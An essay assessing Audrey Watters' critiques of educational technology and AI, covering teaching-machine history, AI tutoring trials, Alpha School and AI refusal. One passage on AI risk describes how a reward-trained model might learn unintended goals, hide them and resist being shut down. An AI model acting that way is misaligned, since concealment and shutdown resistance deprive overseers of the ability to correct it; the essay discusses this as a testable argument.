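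Investors had a great deal of influence over which products schools were offered, but rather less over which ones lasted. Watters sometimes writes as if funders always got what they wanted, but she also calls AltSchool a "massive failure", and it stopped running schools in 2019. inBloom, a national platform for pupils' data backed by the Gates Foundation, had more than $83 million in funding but collapsed in 2014 because of public worries about privacy.

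### Older than Silicon Valley

Watters has reminded the ed-tech industry that personalized instruction by machine is about a century old. Her book *Teaching Machines* traces the idea to Sidney Pressey, an Ohio State University psychologist who built a device in the 1920s that presented multiple-choice questions and marked the answers. In 1933 he called for an "industrial revolution" in education that would free teachers and pupils from drudgery.

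B. F. Skinner, the Harvard behaviourist, took up the idea after he visited his daughter's fourth-grade class in 1953. He noticed that all the children had to work at the same speed and waited days to learn whether their answers were right. His machine divided a subject into a long sequence of tiny steps and told the pupil at once whether each answer was correct. "Each step must be so small that it can always be taken," he wrote. Frequent success would reinforce the behaviour he wanted. In 1958 he installed a dozen machines at Harvard for an undergraduate course and reported that students learned more in less time, though Watters says the students found the machines boring.

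This history complicates the claim about libertarian code, because Skinner was not a libertarian. He thought that people's surroundings, rather than their free choices, explain what they do, and his novel *Walden Two* describes a happy community planned by behavioural scientists. Yet his machine already had the features that Watters reads as individualist: each pupil worked alone and at her own pace.

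Her own research adds a further difficulty. In EDUCAUSE's podcast about the book, *Audrey Watters on the History of Personalized Learning*, she said that Soviet teachers and students used teaching machines more collaboratively and did not see them as a way to individualise education. She concluded that a technology carries some ideology with it, but that people in another culture will use it for other purposes. This view is more cautious and more convincing than the one she had given in Edinburgh.

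The best defence of Watters is that the industry took over an old technique and gave it a new justification. Skinner presented his machine as applied science, while the startups of the 2010s presented theirs as freedom for the individual customer and an escape from a failing public institution. Larry Cuban, a historian of education whom Williamson quotes, also sees an older justification. He compares the new entrepreneurs to the "administrative progressives" of a century ago, who broke knowledge into small pieces and measured everything in the name of efficiency. Business also determined which machines reached schools. Watters told EDUCAUSE that Skinner was too attached to his own design to get it to market, and that companies that cared less about being right sold more.

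This defence concedes, however, that nobody can determine a mechanism's politics from its code alone if the same mechanism could serve a Harvard behaviourist, a Soviet classroom and a Californian startup. A critic can still examine who controls the product and how hard it would be to use it differently. Watters does this well with the learning management system, which universities use to distribute course material and collect assignments. In *The Prime Directive* she argues that it turns teaching into records that managers can measure and hand to somebody else.

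One of the two examples Watters gave EDUCAUSE of technology she likes was Domain of One's Own, a project that began at the University of Mary Washington and gives each student a personal web address on which to publish. She approves of it because the student controls the site and the university supports it. Few educational technologies are more individual, so individualism can't be her whole objection to the others.

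### Does the software teach?

Skinner's complaints about the classroom were reasonable, and a school might accept a good deal of ideology in exchange for a machine that fixed the problems he described. The industry's favourite evidence that a machine can do this is a 1984 paper by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. In her 2025 talk *I'm Sorry. There's Been a Misunderstanding*, Watters put Bloom's "Two-Sigma Problem" on a slide next to a 1966 prediction by Patrick Suppes, a pioneer of computer-based teaching, that millions of children would have a tutor "as well-informed and responsive as Aristotle" within a few years. People were therefore promising machine tutors 18 years before Bloom published a figure they could cite.

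Sigma is the symbol for a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. Bloom used experiments by two of his doctoral students to report that the average pupil with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations above the average pupil in an ordinary class, which put the tutored pupil ahead of about 98% of that class. The tutored pupils also took regular tests and got extra help with whatever they had missed. Pupils who had the same tests and help in a full-sized class gained about one standard deviation, so only about half of the effect came from having a tutor. Bloom's "problem" was to find methods of *group* teaching that worked as well as tutoring, which he thought too expensive for most societies. Some companies cite him to sell every child a private tutor, although he was looking for an alternative to individual tutoring.

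Later research has found much smaller effects. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite a 2024 review in which the average gain from structured human tutoring was 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. This is roughly a seventh of Bloom's figure but still good by the standards of education research. The median effect in a collection of 747 randomised trials was 0.10 standard deviations.

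AI tutors now get results in the same range. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent trials, with 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. For their own courses, instructors designed AI practice tutors, simulated clients, and coaches that asked questions before giving answers. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start immediately or wait a term. On exams without AI, students' scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, but the margin of error runs from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true effect could be slight or very large. Engagement and satisfaction did not change measurably.

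The best-known unfavourable result comes from a Turkish high school, where Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 with nearly a thousand mathematics students. In the study, published in 2025, one group used an ordinary chatbot, another used a version that gave hints written by teachers, and a third had no AI. Both AI groups did much better in practice sessions, but on a later exam without AI, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The hints removed most of the harm, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that the study does not show they produced a gain. Bastani also worked on the 19-university trial, so it is hard to attribute the difference between the two results to opposing groups of researchers.

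Using an ordinary chatbot does not always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and let about half of them use AI. Those students scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the rest on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, although the second figure is less certain. Most of those who used AI asked it to explain things. The few who had it write the essay for them showed no sign of an advantage a week later, but they chose to work that way and may have been weaker or less interested students to begin with.

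Some trials have compared AI tutors with human ones. *StudentBench* (2026) found that the two produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an American test for graduate-school applicants. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the tutoring company Eedi reported on 165 pupils in five British schools. Pupils who had help from Google's model later solved 66.2% of new problems, compared with 60.7% for those who had human tutors alone. The trial was small, and Google was testing its own product.

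In Edinburgh, Watters said of teaching machines that the technology "isn't very good now either", but that is no longer true of the better AI tutors. In the 19-university trial, teachers designed the tools for their own students and could change them when they went wrong. The trial had no comparison group with a standard commercial tutor, so it can't show that the teachers' control produced the gain, which would have supported Watters on a different point. A commercial tutor called Medly did about as well in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), with a gain of 0.33 standard deviations among 644 British pupils revising for school science exams, although almost a third of those who started had dropped out.

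Watters would say that better scores don't answer her objections, and she is partly right. Some of her objections are factual, and researchers could investigate them. She said that students who click through modules were unlikely to love mathematics or major in it, and a university could count how many choose that major. Other objections are about what schools are for. A trial can show that a child learns fractions faster with a software tutor, but a town would still have to decide whether to use the time saved for more fractions or for having the children work something out together.

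## How did Watters turn these arguments on AI, and how do they stand up?

Pupils at Alpha School, a chain of private schools founded in Texas, do reading and maths on software for two hours a day and use the time saved to work on projects for the rest of the day. Alpha has boasted that AI does the instruction, that the school has "no teachers" and that pupils achieve "2.6x" or "6.5x" growth. Watters thinks Alpha is selling an old product under a new name. She had said much the same about personalized learning, and in 2025 and 2026 she applied this and her other arguments about the technology industry to AI.

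### Old products, new names

In *The Alpha Bet*, written in the summer of 2025, Watters said that Alpha's software wasn't AI but "adaptive learning" software, "cleverly rebranded", that gave pupils interactive worksheets. The school called the adults in its classrooms "guides", though some of its job advertisements asked for a teaching certificate. She quoted the maths educator Dan Meyer, who joked that Alpha hadn't replaced teachers with AI but had "replaced poor kids with rich kids." Alpha charged $40,000 a year at the time, and many of its pupils would probably have done well anywhere.

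In *Broken Record*, from May 2026, she traced the change in names from "intelligent tutoring systems" to "adaptive learning", then "personalized learning", then AI tutors. A similarly titled essay from earlier that year, *The Broken Record*, places Alpha after Rocketship, Summit and AltSchool, which she says the same people funded and promoted. She called the odds of a revolution in AI tutoring "non-existent".

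That earlier essay also contains evidence that more than the name has changed. In it, Watters discusses an investigation by Emanuel Maiberg of the news site 404 Media, who found that Alpha was using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write reading passages and exercises. Some of them were garbled, and the company seemed to have copied material from Khan Academy and others. Watters treated this as a scandal, and it may well be one. But the software schools were buying in 2015 did not write its own lessons, even badly.

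Alpha's results are weaker than it advertises. Arshad (2026), in *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha's two-hour AI school day*, reports from internal data that only 42% of pupils reached the school's "2x" learning goal in maths and reading. A child could miss that goal and still be learning faster than usual. But neither the 42% nor the 2.6x can separate the effect of the software from that of having parents who can pay such fees. Researchers told Randolph, in *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?*, that the science was far from settled. Comparing the 2,600 public-school pupils who now use Alpha's software with similar pupils who don't would be a better test.

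The school has grown anyway. Churchill (2026), in *Texas Rejected an AI-Driven School's Bid to Open a Charter*, reports that the state education board turned down Alpha's charter application in 2025, though it approves most of those it reviews. Alpha then quadrupled the number of its private campuses in Texas, and most of them qualify for the state's new vouchers, which pay private-school fees with public money. A spokesperson for the voucher programme, asked whether Alpha had needed to show that its model worked, said, "That wasn't relevant." Watters had written that if there is a tsunami in education, it is "not technological as much as ideological", and Texas's decision to make these campuses eligible without such evidence fits that description well.

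Sal Khan's account of his own chatbot also supported her argument. In a 2023 TED talk he promised every student on the planet an AI tutor and predicted "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen". In *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, a 2026 interview with the education news site Chalkbeat reprinted by the Star-Telegram, he said that for many students the chatbot, Khanmigo, had been "a non-event". He compared it to a teacher who sits at the back of the room and waits for students to ask for help, which most won't do. In *And I Would Have Gotten Away With It Too*, Watters pointed out that Khan Academy had responded by building Khanmigo into the exercises, so students who hadn't wanted it would get it anyway. Khan replied in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that he was not lowering expectations,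 and that helping students requires honesty about what isn't working yet.

Khan's admission supports Watters on what students do with a tutor they are free to ignore, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when they use one. In most of the recent trials, AI was part of a course or a study session, and many of the students learned more. Schools are right to distrust the sales pitch, because it has hardly changed since Suppes promised every child an Aristotle in 1966, but some of the products have now passed tests that were never run on the earlier ones.

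### Drivers and office workers

*Self-Driving School*, from May 2026, opens with Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who left Google's self-driving car project for Uber and founded a church to worship AI. In 2018 he told *The New Yorker* that he didn't know why people study history, because "in technology, all that matters is tomorrow". Watters calls this attitude fundamental to Silicon Valley ideology.

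She answers him by pointing to the 2010s, when the news was full of predictions that self-driving vehicles would soon put millions of taxi drivers and truckers out of work. By her figure, some 8.5 million Americans still drive for a living. The AI industry now predicts a similar collapse in office jobs, and she thinks people should remember the forecast about drivers when they hear this one. She says the earlier forecast failed mostly because the technology "simply cannot do what these engineers promised it could".

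That was too strong even in May. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to *Fortune*'s *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo found that over more than 270 million miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But on 11 November California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. One of Thrun's passengers asked in 2012 what the car would do about a fallen tree, and the industry still doesn't have a complete answer.

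Watters' argument about jobs is stronger. If a taxi driver gives about 100 rides a week, Waymo's cars do the work of some 5,000 drivers, less than a tenth of 1% of her figure of 8.5 million. The forecasters were badly wrong about the date, so it is reasonable to trust their next one less.

The trucking example is harder to apply to office workers. To automate driving, a company has to buy a vehicle for every driver it replaces, but it can automate paperwork by running more copies of a program. Someone can also check a report before anyone relies on it, which isn't possible with a turn in traffic. And office software has improved very quickly. For the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the results were at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's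 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3%. The model still failed at most of the projects, and a job is more than a series of projects, but the history of self-driving trucks gave no reason to expect such a large improvement.

### "Very little reasoning"

In *The Coup* (February 2025), Watters wrote that the industry's AI had enormous computing resources but "very little reasoning" and "not a scrap of ethics or care". She added that it was still full of errors and that anyone who called it the future of research was selling something shallow.

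The part about reasoning is now wrong. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *The Decoder*'s *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The model could not have produced it by stringing words together without reasoning. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), so Watters' complaint about errors still has some merit.

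Watters has not revised her view much. In a talk on 23 November 2026, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, she asked whether AI now works as advertised and answered, "Um no. It is not." She also said that she mostly doesn't keep up with the field because she is trying to stay offline. That is a poor basis for saying what the technology can't do. She is right that engineers should know the history of their field, but her own judgment of AI should take account of the past two years of that history.

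AI's ability to do mathematics has no bearing on the other half of her sentence, about ethics and care, since a company can build a system that proves theorems and still sell it to schools carelessly.

### From libertarianism to eugenics

By early 2025 Watters thought "libertarian" was too mild a word for the technology industry's politics. That January, she went through a week of statements by powerful men in *Venture-Backed Conspiracies*. Paul Graham, who founded the startup programme Y Combinator, had published an essay tracing "wokeness" to the humanities departments of the 1980s. In the *Financial Times*, Thiel had called on the government to reveal its secrets about the origins of COVID and the Kennedy assassination. Zuckerberg had told the podcaster Joe Rogan that companies needed more "masculine energy". She set these beside Andreessen's 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which she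 thought echoed the Italian Futurist Filippo Marinetti, whose own manifesto glorified war and contempt for women.

These statements are on the record, and the comparison with Marinetti is fair, since Andreessen's manifesto names him among its "patron saints". Watters also found a direct link to AI in Graham's essay, which thanks Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for reading a draft. Together they are good evidence that some of the industry's most powerful people have turned to the right, but weaker evidence about everyone else in it. Watters' claim in *Self-Driving School* that "they're all libertarians" contradicts the 2017 survey by Broockman and colleagues, in which most founders wanted higher taxes on the rich. Some of those founders may have changed their minds since, but she offers no newer survey.

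In *The Coup* she went further and wrote that intelligence, "artificial or otherwise", has always been a technology for ranking people and "a technology of eugenics", the movement to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. This claim has a basis in history. Lewis Terman, the Stanford psychologist who published the Stanford-Binet intelligence test in 1916, was a eugenicist. *A hotbed of eugenics* (Cockerell, 2026) describes Stanford as a hub of scientific racism and argues that Silicon Valley is reviving the old language of "human betterment" along with an interest in breeding "super babies".

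"Always" is wrong, though, because Alfred Binet, whose French test Terman adapted, designed it to find children who needed extra help at school. The history of intelligence testing is also about how people used those tests, so it's unclear how much of it applies to a chatbot. Some AI systems do sort people. Watters has linked to Charlotta Kronblad's account of taking a Swedish school-admissions algorithm to court, and to research which found that AI gave Black students more praise and less criticism. Those are specific faults that a court or a researcher can investigate. A program that explains fractions to a child doesn't rank anyone, even though it is also called AI.

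Watters makes a better case when she doesn't rely on the word "intelligence." In *The Coup*, published while Elon Musk's team was cutting the federal government, she quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who argued that automation leaves fewer people inside an institution to contest what its leaders do. Officials can refuse or leak an order, which software usually can't do. This argument doesn't require anyone to be a eugenicist, and it would apply equally to a government she liked.

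### The end of the world again

Since her 2013 essay on disruption, Watters has treated predictions of the Singularity, the moment when machines surpass human intelligence, as another end-times story. Levandowski's church makes it easy to see them that way. In the November talk, she applied the same reading to the "doomers", her word for people who think a superintelligent AI could soon destroy humanity.

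Watters' example was a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. She calls him Joseph Coxon, but *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) gives his first name as Jacob. Watters objected that people like him "vastly exaggerate AI's capabilities" and ignore society's ability to respond, so that in their story technology "has all the agency; humans, none".

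The technical case for worrying about AI starts from how developers train models, not from a prophecy. Instead of writing a model's goals line by line, they reward behaviour that looks right, and the model may learn to pursue whatever earns the reward, which can differ from what they intended. If such a system were capable enough, it would have a reason to hide the difference and to stop people from turning it off, because it couldn't achieve its goal once it was off. Each step is open to argument, and researchers can test some of them. Watters' remark about exaggerated capabilities doesn't address the reasoning about goals, and the capabilities have grown a great deal since she first dismissed them.

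Knowing where a story comes from can explain why people are ready to believe it, but not whether it is true. Watters usually asks who gains when others believe a story, and here the answer is awkward. An executive who says his product is powerful enough to end the world may be advertising it, but Coxon gave up his job to say so.

Watters' point about agency is more interesting, but it doesn't apply to Coxon either. He wants AI companies to slow down, which makes sense only if people can still choose, so he is closer to her on that question than she acknowledges.

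### Saying no

The main target of the November talk was a view much more moderate than Coxon's. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024), argued that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be large but gradual, because organisations take decades to adopt new tools, and they reject both utopian and dystopian accounts that treat it as something like a separate species.

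Watters asked what had changed between "snake oil" and "normal", and suggested that society might have grown used to fraud. She admitted that this reading could be ungenerous, and it is, because the book, as she quotes it, had applied "snake oil" only to AI that "does not and cannot work as advertised". Its authors could therefore call other kinds of AI normal without contradicting themselves.

Her stronger objection draws on the historian David Noble. She said that calling a technology normal places it on a path of progress that supposedly runs in only one direction. In *Forces of Production*, Noble showed how postwar American industry chose between two ways of automating machine tools. One recorded a skilled machinist's movements and played them back. The other, numerical control, let engineers write the instructions away from the shop floor, and managers preferred it partly because it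 took control away from the machinists. Either method would have looked like progress in hindsight. Schools face a similar choice between AI tutors that teachers design for their own classes, as in the 19-university trial, and tutors that a company supplies ready-made. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this, since their forecast of slow adoption also depends on what institutions decide.

Watters had opened *Ed-Tech is Management*, published on 4 November, with another line from Noble, that technical people come to see things as managers do and not as workers do. In *The Work Ahead* she described that essay as about "managed services" and outsourcing. Two days before it appeared, in a talk at Princeton called *The Blackboard Way of Knowledge*, she had argued that the learning management system prepared the way for AI in schools. As an example, she describes in *Broken Record* how Arizona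 State University took lectures and other course materials out of its learning management system, without the professors' knowledge, to build Atomic, a chatbot that sells short lessons for $5 a month. Atomic bears out the warning about learning management systems she gave ten months earlier in *The Prime Directive*.

Her answer is AI refusal. She argues that schools and individuals may decline AI, and often should, instead of managing its use. In *The Right to Say "No"*, she wrote that a 2025 symposium at Duquesne University was the first technology event of her career where anyone had presented "no" as a viable option. In *Present Company Excepted*, from October 2026, she called the claim that "generative AI is here to stay" speculation, and pointed to school districts that had already adopted bans and moratoriums. She is right, and a district that turns down one product can still buy another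 later. Refusing becomes harder once a school depends on a single supplier. In *The Work Ahead*, she accuses Google of threatening to cut off schools' access to its search engine if they won't use its AI.

A school that refuses to buy AI can do little, however, to stop its pupils from using it elsewhere. When OpenAI released a "study mode" that holds back answers, Watters observed that students could simply go back to ordinary ChatGPT for their homework, and pupils whose school has no AI can use it too. If the software works, a ban also deprives pupils of its benefits, and they lose the most where there is least to replace it, as in the Malawian schools that use tablets to supplement ordinary lessons.

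Watters sees at least part of this problem. In the October essay she asked other critics of classroom technology to say what they want instead, and warned that without a progressive vision of education they might get the same bad schooling with paper in place of screens. New York City now limits pupils' screen time, and she noted that the rule will have very different effects in schools that never had textbooks. Those schools would need money for books before refusing technology could do their pupils much good.
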